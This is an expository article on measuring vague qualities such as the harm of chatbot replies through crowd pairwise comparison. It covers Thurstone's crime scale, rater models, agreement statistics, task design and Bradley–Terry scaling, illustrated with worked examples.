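# Non-expert crowd judgement of vague qualities such as harm through adaptive pairwise comparison

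## What is being measured and why raters compare pairs

Pairwise comparison measures qualities that no instrument can, such as the beauty of a painting or the seriousness of a crime. People look at two items at a time and pick the one that has more of the quality, and a statistical procedure turns many of these choices into a ranking or a scale. AI researchers use the method to rank a model's responses by how harmful or helpful they are. The people choosing are often crowd raters, who do short paid tasks online and have no specialist training in what they judge.

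Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to manage a child's fever. One reply is short and calm, and recommends fluids, rest and light clothing, but it omits that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Another includes that warning, but in the last line of a long, rambling answer, where a tired parent may never reach it. Both faults come from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), in which fifteen physicians assessed chatbot answers with examples like these to guide them. Most people could probably decide in under a minute which reply is more harmful, but few could write down the rule they used.

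### Why harm is hard to define

"Mary has 11 siblings" is precise because counting settles whether it is true, while "Mary has many siblings" is vague because someone can know the number and still doubt whether it counts as "many". *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), the source of this example, distinguishes several things that a vague word leaves open. One is the threshold, since "tall" means taller than some height that nobody has fixed. Another is the weighting of dimensions. "Intelligent" covers several abilities, but its meaning doesn't specify how to combine them. Speakers can choose different thresholds and weightings without misusing the language.

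Harm depends on both likelihood and severity, but the word "harmful" doesn't specify how to weigh them. It therefore doesn't settle whether a reply that is likely to cause a slight injury is more harmful than one that is unlikely to cause a fatal injury.

Some cases, though, are doubtful because information is missing, not because the word is vague. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index, which settles the question. Other borderline cases can't be settled by any method of inquiry, because the question itself is incomplete. The fever replies contain both sorts of doubt. A physician knows better than a crowd rater whether a feverish newborn is in danger, since that is a medical fact. But medical training gives no special authority on whether leaving out a warning harms the parent or only fails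 to help, because that doubt is about the word "harm".

Philosophers have tried to define harm. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition is comparative, and says roughly that an event harms a person who would have been better off without it. This definition has well-known counterexamples. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Their own definition compares an outcome with a default, and they accept that people may disagree about the default. For instance, when an automated scan misses a tumour, the family compares the result with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with what its policy allowed. Similarly, the short fever reply may do no harm compared with no reply, but it does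 a great deal compared with a competent nurse's answer.

In *PluriHarms* (2026), people who rated the harm of requests to AI systems disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high range, about 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Scoring one item or choosing between two

There are two main designs for measuring such a quality. In the first, specialists write an expert rubric, which is a list of criteria, and raters score one item at a time against it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a typical rubric. Raters score each answer's likelihood and severity of harm, each from 1 to 7, with a description beside every number. The example beside a likelihood of 4 is "Incomplete advice for a medical condition", and a severity of 7 means death or permanent disability. The short fever reply might therefore get a 4 for likelihood and a 7 for severity, and someone must still decide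 how to combine the two scores.

Rubrics for neighbouring subjects look different. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on mental-health replies, uses five levels of severity, numbered in the opposite direction (1 is the worst), and ties likelihood to percentages, so "near-certain" means above 80%. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians score whole conversations on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot detects a possible risk and whether it guides the user to human care. These are all reasonable choices by specialists, but they needn't produce the same order, so "the expert ordering" always means the ordering under a particular rubric.

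A rubric mainly assumes that quality can be divided into criteria its writers can list beforehand. When that assumption holds, rubrics have large benefits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point to transparency and being able to audit each score criterion by criterion. When the assumption fails, raters miss whatever the rubric's writers did not foresee. Raters may also let their overall impression influence how they score every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect.

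Another weakness of scores is that raters use the numbers differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator's average score on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Much of that spread comes from personal habits in using the scale.

Comparison, the second design, removes this difficulty. Raters shown photographs of a clear smile, a clearly unsmiling face and something in between struggle to label the third "smiling" or "not smiling", but they can order any two of the three, as *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) explains. Each picture in a pair is the reference point for the other, so a rater's private threshold no longer affects the answer. *A practical guide and software for analysing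 pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that the task is simple enough for people without expertise.

Comparing pairs does not remove differences in how raters weigh the dimensions of harm. Two raters can agree on every fact about the fever replies and still choose differently, because one cares more about how bad the outcome could be and the other about how likely it is. Comparison assumes that raters can place both items on a single scale from less to more harmful. It also yields only relative positions. If every reply in a set is dangerous, one of them still comes out as the least harmful, and the choices don't show that it is dangerous too, whereas a rubric with described levels does.

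Writing a rubric takes expensive specialist time, and each rater must then give 100 scores for 100 replies. Pairwise comparison needs no rubric, but $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs. The ten paintings in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) formed 45 pairs, and 100 replies would form 4,950.

A single comparison is quicker than a rubric score. The lawyers whom Yang and colleagues recruited to judge legal drafts took a median of 4.73 minutes for a rubric score and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. At those speeds, one rater would need about 8 hours to score 100 items and about 158 hours to compare every pair. In 8 hours, the rater could make about 246 comparisons, or 5% of the pairs. Crowd raters reading short replies would work faster, but the number of pairs would grow with the number of items in the same way. Researchers therefore use sorting algorithms, which follow a fixed procedure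 to order a list two items at a time, and adaptive selection, in which the answers so far determine the next pair.

### Thurstone and the seriousness of crimes

The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory behind pairwise comparison in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Others had already built scales for handwriting and English composition. Thurstone explained why such scales might work, and claimed that his explanation held for any attribute "about which we can think 'more' or 'less'". He acknowledged that the resulting scale was "at best an artificial construct".

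In the same year, Thurstone applied the idea to something close to harm. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* describes a study in which 266 students at the University of Chicago judged nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 pairs. They had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they were guessing. Everyone received a sheet of definitions because some students in earlier trials had not known all the terms.

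Thurstone's central idea was to infer how far apart two items are from how much people disagree about their order. If 90% of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart on the scale than B and C. The scale values are calculated from these proportions, so nobody has to give a crime a number. To check the finished scale, Thurstone used it to predict the original proportions. He predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had. Other predictions were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points.

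When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% judged homicide more serious, yet rape ranked highest on the scale. This can happen because an item's position depends on its comparisons with all the other items, which can outweigh a narrow majority in one pair. Thurstone acknowledged that unreliable data might also explain the result.

Thurstone measured seriousness "as judged", and he wrote that the group's order might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The order also came from a particular group at a particular time. About seventy years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs to 260 college students, and the two sets of scale values correlated at 0.51. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, which seems generous, since a correlation of 0.51 means that the two scales share about a quarter of their variation. Bootlegging moved the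 most, which is unsurprising because Thurstone's students lived under Prohibition.

Some people refuse the task. In *Seriousness of Crimes*, a follow-up that used Thurstone's method, 80 of 158 judges returned the questionnaire and 13 others sent letters of criticism. Many felt unable to compare crimes without the facts of a case. If they had followed Thurstone's instruction to guess, the data would not have shown which of their answers were guesses.

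### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A kitchen scale is reliable if the same bag of flour reads 500 grams every morning. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the quality its user wants to measure. A written test on road signs can give a learner driver the same mark every week and still reveal little about how well she drives.

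Random error is variation that averages out. When ten parents time a school race by hand, some press the stopwatch early and some late, so the average of their times is usually close to the true time. Shared bias is an error that most people make in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't remove it. For example, if equal amounts of juice are poured into a tall thin glass and a short wide one, most people will say the tall one holds more.

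Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the more harmful reply, independently of the others. A majority of 11 raters is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Now suppose most raters have never heard of the rule about young babies and find the short reply's calm tone reassuring, so each has a 60% chance of choosing the less harmful reply. The extra raters then make the result more reliable without making it more valid, because a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

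Single scores can be very unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that two requests to an AI system, worded differently but with the same dangerous content, received harm scores of 100 and 0. The example was chosen because it is extreme, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

Raters who compare texts may share a bias toward longer ones. Lawyers comparing drafts chose the better ones more often than chance, and Yang and colleagues associate about 66% of that above-chance advantage with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps a good draft as much as being shorter hurts it. They add that thorough legal work may be longer, in which case some of this effect is not bias. They also warn that raters who agree with one another may all be responding to a surface feature.

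Any crowd ordering raises two questions. The first is whether the procedure can recover the order the crowd would give if it judged every pair many times. The second is whether experts would give that same order. Repeating the procedure with fresh raters from the same crowd helps answer the first question, but the second requires a comparison with expert judgements.

### How to read the agreement figures

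A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how far two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, -1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The commonest version is Spearman's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. If experts order five replies from most to least harmful as A, B, C, D, E, a crowd that orders them B, A, C, E, D has swapped two pairs of neighbours, and its $\rho$ is 0.8. A crowd that orders them B, C, D, E, A has put the most harmful reply last but kept the other four in the experts' order, and its $\rho$ is 0. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that the two orders arrange alike minus the share they arrange differently, which is 0.6 for the first crowd and 0.2 for the second.

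Neither figure shows where in the ranking the mistakes lie. Swapping the two most harmful replies lowers either figure as much as swapping the two least harmful, although the first mistake may matter far more. Both figures also depend on the choice of items, since almost anyone can order a set that runs from harmless to lethal. A correlation of 1 is rarely the right standard, because individual annotators don't fully agree even with their own group. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' Spearman correlations with their group's consensus ran from 0.777 to 0.923 when they compared pairs, and from 0.714 to 0.870 when they scored single items.

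For separate judgements, as opposed to whole orders, the simplest figure is the percentage on which two people agree. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins over a choice between two replies will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so they exceeded chance by 21.4 percentage points out of a possible 50. That ratio, 0.428, is the kappa the study reports.

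Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each call 90% of replies safe, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Similar rates of agreement can therefore come with different kappas. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), one model judge (a language model that compares responses in place of a person) agreed with the human majority 75.3% of the time and had a kappa of 0.44. Another agreed 73.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.27.

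Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers and with graded scores, where a gap between 1 and 7 should count for more than a gap between 6 and 7. Researchers label values of both measures loosely. *AlignSurvey* (2025) treats 0.60 as the commonly accepted threshold and calls values just above it "moderate", the same word that the report study uses for 0.428. A better guide is the agreement among experts on the same kind of material, which in the report study was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

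## How a non-expert judges a pair

A rater comparing two replies reads both, forms an impression of how harmful each one is, and clicks on one. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, describes these steps with a simple mathematical model. The model separates the disagreements that comparison removes from those that remain.

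### From features to a click

In the model, the rater notices the features of an item, such as the number of swear words in an online comment. The rater gives each feature a weight, which reflects how much it matters to their own idea of the quality, and adds up the results:

$$\theta = \sum_k X_k \omega_k$$

Here $X_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the item, $\omega_k$ is the rater's weight for that feature, and $\theta$ is how strong the quality seems to that rater. All raters use the same features, but each has their own weights, whose squares add up to 1. The authors assume that people do this without being aware of it.

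The rater then compares the reply's $\theta$ with a private threshold if the question is "Is this reply harmful?", or with the other reply's $\theta$ if the question is "Which reply is more harmful?"

Suppose Ana and Ben judge three replies about a child's fever. Reply A is short and calm but omits the emergency warning for young babies. Reply B recommends a cold bath, which will probably distress the child but is unlikely to cause serious injury. Reply C gives the warning first and leaves out only the advice about light clothing. Ana and Ben both rate the likelihood and severity of harm from 0 to 10, then weight likelihood by 0.6 and severity by 0.8. They both give reply A a 4 for likelihood and a 9 for severity, so its score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.6. Ana's threshold is 5 and Ben's is 9.

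| Reply | Likelihood | Severity | Perceived harm | Ana's label | Ben's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 9.6 | harmful | harmful |
| B | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | harmful | not harmful |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | not harmful | not harmful |

Ana and Ben would make the same choice in all three possible pairs, but they disagree about whether B is harmful. Someone who saw only their labels couldn't tell that they perceive B the same way. Comparison removes this disagreement because their thresholds don't affect their choices.

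Carla uses a weight of 0.8 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity. She perceives a harm of 8.6 in A and 9.0 in B, so she judges B more harmful. She disagrees with Ana and Ben because her weights differ from theirs, so comparison can't remove the disagreement. More raters would show how common her weights are, but not whether they are right.

Adding likelihood to severity is crude, because an event with no severity does no harm however likely it is. The model can account for this by including the product of the two as another feature. The model also gives each person their own weights, which has some support from people's use of chatbots. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who leaned towards asking for shorter responses also gave length less weight when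 they rated responses in other conversations.

Comparison can also be difficult, because two items may seem too similar to order. In the model, a rater can't reliably order them if the difference between them is below some cutoff. Ben perceives a difference of 1.8 between A and B, so with a cutoff of 2 he would call them equal.

### Comparison against majority vote

Narimanzadeh and colleagues used the model to simulate 100 raters judging 512 items, which could represent online comments of varying toxicity. Each comment had a true level of toxicity and counted as toxic if that level was above average. Under the majority-vote method, three raters labelled each comment "toxic" or "not toxic" and the more common label won, which took 1,536 votes. Under the comparison method, raters judged randomly chosen pairs, and Elo, a scoring system best known from chess, converted their choices into ratings.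 Comments with above-average ratings then received the label "toxic".

The researchers scored both sets of labels by $F_1$, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses toxic comments or wrongly flags others. They changed one condition at a time:

- When raters' thresholds varied more, the advantage of comparison grew, as the worked example would suggest.
- When raters' perceptions of the same comment varied more, the two methods did equally well with equal numbers of judgements. Comparison pulled ahead when it had more judgements than the three votes per comment. The same happened when more of the raters answered at random.
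- When raters found it harder to tell similar comments apart, comparison at first became more accurate. An "equal" answer moves two ratings closer together, which is useful information if the comments really are similar. Accuracy fell once the cutoff passed 0.8, on a scale where the true levels had a standard deviation of 1. At a cutoff of 2, many raters would be unable to order a comment from the 20th percentile and one from the 80th.

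Majority vote can also use more than three votes per comment. In tests of this with widely varying thresholds, comparison still outperformed majority vote at equal numbers of judgements, although the gap narrowed slightly.

They also simulated a shared bias. Half of the comments had a feature that shouldn't affect the judgement, such as a profile photo suggesting the poster's race, and raters on average leaned the same way when they saw it. Comparison reproduced this bias, but generally much less than majority vote did. The authors attribute the difference to majority vote discarding the minority's answers. If two of three raters are influenced by the photo, the third rater's answer has no effect on the label.

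These results show what would happen if people judged as the model assumes, so they can't show that people do. The design may also favour comparison, because it defines a toxic comment as one above the average, and the comparison method splits its ratings at the average too. In a real collection, perhaps 3% of comments are toxic, and comparisons alone wouldn't show where to draw the line. The design may also favour comparison by testing it against yes-or-no labels, a weak alternative that records much less than a score from 1 to 9.

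One experiment used real raters to estimate how many comparisons the method needs. Two raters judged each of the 820 possible pairs of 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. The experiment didn't collect majority votes on the same conversations, so all the evidence that comparison beats majority vote comes from simulations.

### Setting up the task

The wording of the question affects which features raters consider. In the Twitter experiment, the researchers wanted to measure how controversial each conversation was, but they asked raters which one showed "a higher level of disagreement" among its participants. This wording probably leads raters to weigh features more similarly, but it also narrows what the study measures. For example, a conversation in which everyone agrees on an outrageous claim shows no disagreement, though it is controversial in one sense.

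Some qualities may not suit comparison. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) tried several ways of asking whether a chatbot's turn in a conversation was reasonable, including pairwise comparison, and adopted a yes-or-no question after a pilot study. It concluded that if people mainly see reasonableness as present or absent, making them compare two responses adds noise and lowers agreement. Harm may be partly like this, since a rater who must choose the more harmful of two harmless replies can only guess or pick on some other ground.

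Researchers must therefore decide whether to allow ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators from a commercial vendor compare AI responses. The researchers offered no "equally good" option, so that annotators would look harder for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Annotators could reject a pair only if both responses were too bad to compare. Even so, in 22% of the samples, annotators disagreed and their answers averaged out to no preference. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators could by contrast declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each side.

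Whether to offer a tie option probably depends on the number of raters per pair. If 20 people must choose between two equally harmful replies, they will split roughly evenly, which shows that the replies are close. If only one person judges the pair, a guess looks the same as a firm opinion, so a tie option would be more informative.

Raters can also say how strong their preference is. In *Command A*, the options "slightly better" and "much better" didn't change the ranking of the models, but they helped annotators feel confident in their answers. Wang and colleagues used preference strengths to train reward models, which predict people's preferences. Giving strong preferences more influence in training raised a model's benchmark score from 91.5 to 92.7, while another way of using the same information left it at 91.5. However, strength options bring back personal scales, since one rater's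 "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

In the same data, agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers to each pair and removed pairs where those answers were still far apart, as well as pairs with no overall preference. This filtering may be sensible before training a model, but it removed much of the disagreement, so 0.878 is a poor measure of how well people agree.

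The order of presentation may also affect judgements. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses. Annotators had also scored each response separately, and the second scored higher for helpfulness in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This similar gap fits the idea that the second responses were slightly better, but annotators saw both responses together, so order could have affected the scores too.

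Researchers can test directly whether position affects judgements by showing people the same pairs in both orders, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did. Most studies need only shuffle the order at random. Raters may still favour one side of the screen, but each reply then benefits about equally often, so a shared bias becomes random error. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues instead estimate the effect of position and correct for it when calculating the ranking, in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019). They report that this produced more accurate rankings than established models did on real crowd data.

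Long texts are also a problem, because raters must read two of them for each comparison. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people vote between replies from two AI models, and warns that some may vote without reading both carefully. It also mentions evidence that the beginning of a reply influences the choice too much. For example, a rater who skims the long fever reply from the previous section may miss its warning and conclude that both replies lack one. In the Twitter experiment, raters saw at most five direct replies to each post, which limited the reading but also hid part of the longer conversations.

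To detect random clicking, researchers mix in control questions with known answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used words and phrases they had annotated themselves and discarded all answers from any worker who scored below 70% on these checks. If a study applied the same rule to pairs, a handful of checks wouldn't be enough, because someone tossing a coin would pass a set of 10 control questions about 17% of the time and a set of 20 about 6% of the time.

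For a vague quality, a control question must have an answer that no attentive person would dispute. Otherwise it excludes people such as Carla, whose weights differ from the researchers', and the remaining raters agree more only because the dissenters were excluded. Narimanzadeh and colleagues recommend using control pairs whose items were rated far apart in a pilot study. They also suggest checking whether a rater's choices become more predictable as the gap between two items' ratings grows, with those ratings calculated without that rater's answers.

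Their raters earned $0.20 per comparison, for a target of $12 an hour. Eight reviews by raters gave a median time of 44.5 seconds, or about $16 an hour. At $0.20 each, all 1,640 judgements would have cost $328 before any platform fees. The authors estimate that labelling 1,000 conversations with an $F_1$ of 0.8 would take nearly 16,000 comparisons, or about $3,200. Paying per task rewards speed, so basing the rate on too low an estimate of reading time encourages raters to skim.

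### Pairs, rating scales and sets of four

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons across a variety of tasks. This was despite scores seeming to give more information, since a score can take 100 different values and a choice between two items can take only two. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, under standard assumptions, as judgements accumulate, the errors of both methods shrink at the same rate. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy each judgement is, which researchers can measure in a small pilot.

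Best–worst scaling is a third format, in which raters see several items, usually four, and pick the one with the most of the quality and the one with the least. If a rater sees replies A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most harmful and D as the least, those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. The simplest score for an item is the percentage of times raters picked it as the most harmful minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least.

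Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd raters used both formats to judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, with the same total number of annotations in each. They measured reliability by randomly splitting the annotations in half, calculating a set of scores from each half, and correlating the two sets. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the annotations that the rating scale needed.

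The difference was much larger for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. For 83 positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the reliability was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale. Individual raters were also inconsistent with themselves. When they rescored 180 of the terms a few minutes to a few days later, 37% of the scores changed, by an average of 1.27 points.

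Most chatbot replies are far longer than these phrases. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) applied best–worst scaling to whole tweets and reported split-half correlations between 0.84 and 0.88 for fear, joy and sadness, and slightly lower for anger. These figures measure only reliability, which a shared bias could increase.

Annotation counts also understate the work in best–worst scaling, because each annotation involves reading four items and giving two answers. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category label. If that ratio held for Kiritchenko and Mohammad's task, 30% as many annotations would take 1.35 times as long in total, so no time would be saved. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is only a rough check.

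Han and colleagues argue for a simpler format, in which raters score one item at a time with a slider. They had crowd workers judge how positive product reviews were, and compared the slider with a procedure that repeats best–worst choices until every review falls into one of 27 ordered groups. The slider gave similar results at a lower cost. On a sample of 100 reviews, average slider scores and scores on a seven-point scale both had a Spearman correlation of 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings. This is good evidence that comparison is not always worth the effort.

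But a product review usually makes the writer's opinion obvious. When workers used the slider to score replies in conversations, which are closer to chatbot answers, their scores correlated with one another at only about 0.3. The researchers collected no best–worst judgements of those replies, so it's unclear whether comparison would have worked better for them.

Comparison can show differences that scores do not show. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

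How much time comparison saves depends on the task. The lawyers in the previous section compared legal drafts in less than half the time they needed for a rubric score. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged how well captions fitted images, and comparison was not significantly faster than rating. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. Scoring a short, simple item takes little thought, so comparison can save little time.

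### Length, tone and differences on two aspects

Raters may take length or a confident tone as a sign of good advice, whether they score one reply or compare two. *compar:IA* warns that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational replies, or those with more emojis, even when the information is no better. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model judges across languages, model judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people leaned towards the longer answer slightly more than the models did.

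It's hard to tell how much of this is bias. In Yang and colleagues' legal drafts, the better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer draft would have done far better than the 66.9% the lawyers achieved. The researchers then had 12 of the lawyers judge some of the pairs again, using new versions that reversed which draft was longer. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because changing a draft's length can also change its quality.

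Following preferences can be dangerous in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between clinical answers with scores from a rubric. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and answers ranked higher on preference tended to do worse on the parts of the rubric most critical to safety. Asking which answer is more harmful, instead of which is better, might reduce the problem by directing attention to safety, but it wouldn't help raters who can't recognise the danger.

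Pairs that differ on two aspects of a quality cause a less visible problem. In the worked example, reply A is worse on severity and reply B is worse on likelihood. If 60% of raters share Ana's weights and 40% share Carla's, raters will choose A as the more harmful reply in 60% of its comparisons with B. The same result could arise if all raters had identical weights but found the two replies hard to tell apart. A method that infers distance from disagreement, as Thurstone's does, would place A and B equally close together in both cases, even though the disagreement in the first case is between two groups with settled and opposite views.

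Researchers can test whether raters were unsure or weighed likelihood and severity differently by showing them the same pair again. Many will change their answers if they were unsure, but most will repeat them if they weighed the two differently. Written reasons also help, which is one purpose of the justifications that Wang and colleagues collected with each preference. Researchers could instead ask about likelihood and severity in separate comparisons, but they would then have to combine the two results, as they do with rubric scores.

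## From noisy choices to a scale

The researcher has a vote count for each pair of items, such as 7 to 3, and turns these counts into a scale with a formula that links the share of votes to the distance between two items on the scale. The two standard formulas come from Thurstone and from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

### Two formulas for a noisy choice

Thurstone assumed that an item can affect the same person differently on different occasions. He called the reaction a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his law doesn't depend on the answer.

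In modern notation, each item $i$ has a position $s_i$ on the scale, and a rater perceives it at $s_i$ plus a random error. The error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The rater chooses $i$ over $j$ if $i$ seems stronger at that moment. If the two errors are independent, the perceived difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean $s_i - s_j$ and variance $\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2$. The chance of choosing $i$ is the chance that this difference is above zero:

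$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, which is 50% at $z = 0$, 84% at $z = 1$ and 98% at $z = 2$.

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone gave the complete law, which also includes a correlation between the two errors. An anxious rater, for example, may see both replies as more harmful than usual. But vote counts can't determine all these quantities, since each new pair adds one vote share and one unknown correlation. A simplified version, Case V, assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1, the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$.

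Thurstone applied Case V to a group of people, so its "error" covers both one person's changes of mind and differences between people, such as Ana's and Carla's different weights in the previous section.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength $p_i$ and works like a raffle. If A holds 7 tickets and B holds 3, A wins 70% of the draws. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{s_i}$ turns this into a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

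$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A difference of 1 gives the stronger item 73% of the votes, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 7–3 split on its own implies a difference of $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$.

The two curves have almost the same shape. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that the models perform very similarly, and uses Bradley–Terry because computing $\Phi$ many times is slower.

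### A fit by hand

Suppose three replies tell someone how to treat a burned hand. Reply A recommends ice, B recommends butter, and C recommends cool water but doesn't say for how long. Ten raters judge which reply in each pair is more harmful. They choose A over B by 7 to 3, B over C by 7 to 3, and A over C by 8 to 2.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make these votes most probable. For the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when each reply's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. Since A is as far above half as C is below it, the scores must be $+s$, 0 and $-s$. The expected wins for A are 10 times its chance of beating B, plus 10 times its chance of beating C, which is twice as far away:

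$$\frac{10}{1+e^{-s}} + \frac{10}{1+e^{-2s}} = 15$$

Trial and error is enough to solve this.

| Value of $s$ | Expected wins over B | Expected wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 1.00 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.76 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 15.0 |

The scores are therefore about +0.76, 0 and -0.76. They predict that A will get 68% of the votes against B and 82% against C, whereas it actually got 70% and 80%. The predictions are slightly off because the votes give two different estimates of the difference between A and C. Their direct comparison implies 1.39, while their comparisons with B imply 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.69. The fitted difference, 1.51, lies between the two. Thurstone's Case V uses a different unit, so it gives scores of about +0.65, 0 and -0.65 for the same votes, but its predictions also round to 68% and 82%.

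With only thirty votes, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.57, so a difference of 0.76 could easily be chance. The difference between A and C is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that the crowd considers A more harmful than C.

The next table shows what happens if the majorities stay the same but the raters agree less or more.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted scores |
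|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 6–4 | 7–3 | +0.42, 0, -0.42 |
| 7–3 | 7–3 | 8–2 | +0.76, 0, -0.76 |
| 9–1 | 9–1 | 10–0 | +2.31, 0, -2.31 |

Someone who recorded only the winner of each pair would see three identical results. The distances come entirely from the rate of disagreement.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this information is useful. On a crowdsourcing platform, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of passages from 491 documents, choosing the passage that was harder to read. Each document had a known reading level from 1 to 12. A Bradley–Terry fit to every vote put 68.2% of the document pairs in the right order. When the researchers first replaced each pair's votes with its majority winner, discarding how the votes were split, the figure fell slightly to 66.9%.

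### Shifts, undefeated items and weak links

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the models' predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The three burn replies could just as well have scores of 10.76, 10 and 9.24. Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention, such as by making the scores add up to zero, so that a score of zero means average for the set.

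The unit is relative too. Raters who read carefully will agree more often than distracted ones, so their scores for the same replies will be more spread out. If one crowd compares replies 1 to 50 and another compares replies 51 to 100, the two scales do not share a zero and may not share a unit, so a score of 1 on one scale may represent more or less harm than a score of 1 on the other.

An item that wins every comparison has no finite best score. If A beats B by 10 to 0, a score difference of 3 predicts 95% of the votes for A and a difference of 5 predicts 99.3%, so a larger difference always fits better. The same thing happens with groups. If replies A and B sometimes beat each other, as do C and D, but C and D lose every comparison with A and B, the best fit is never reached because the gap between the two groups' scores grows without limit. A finite solution exists only if a chain of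 wins leads from every item to every other.

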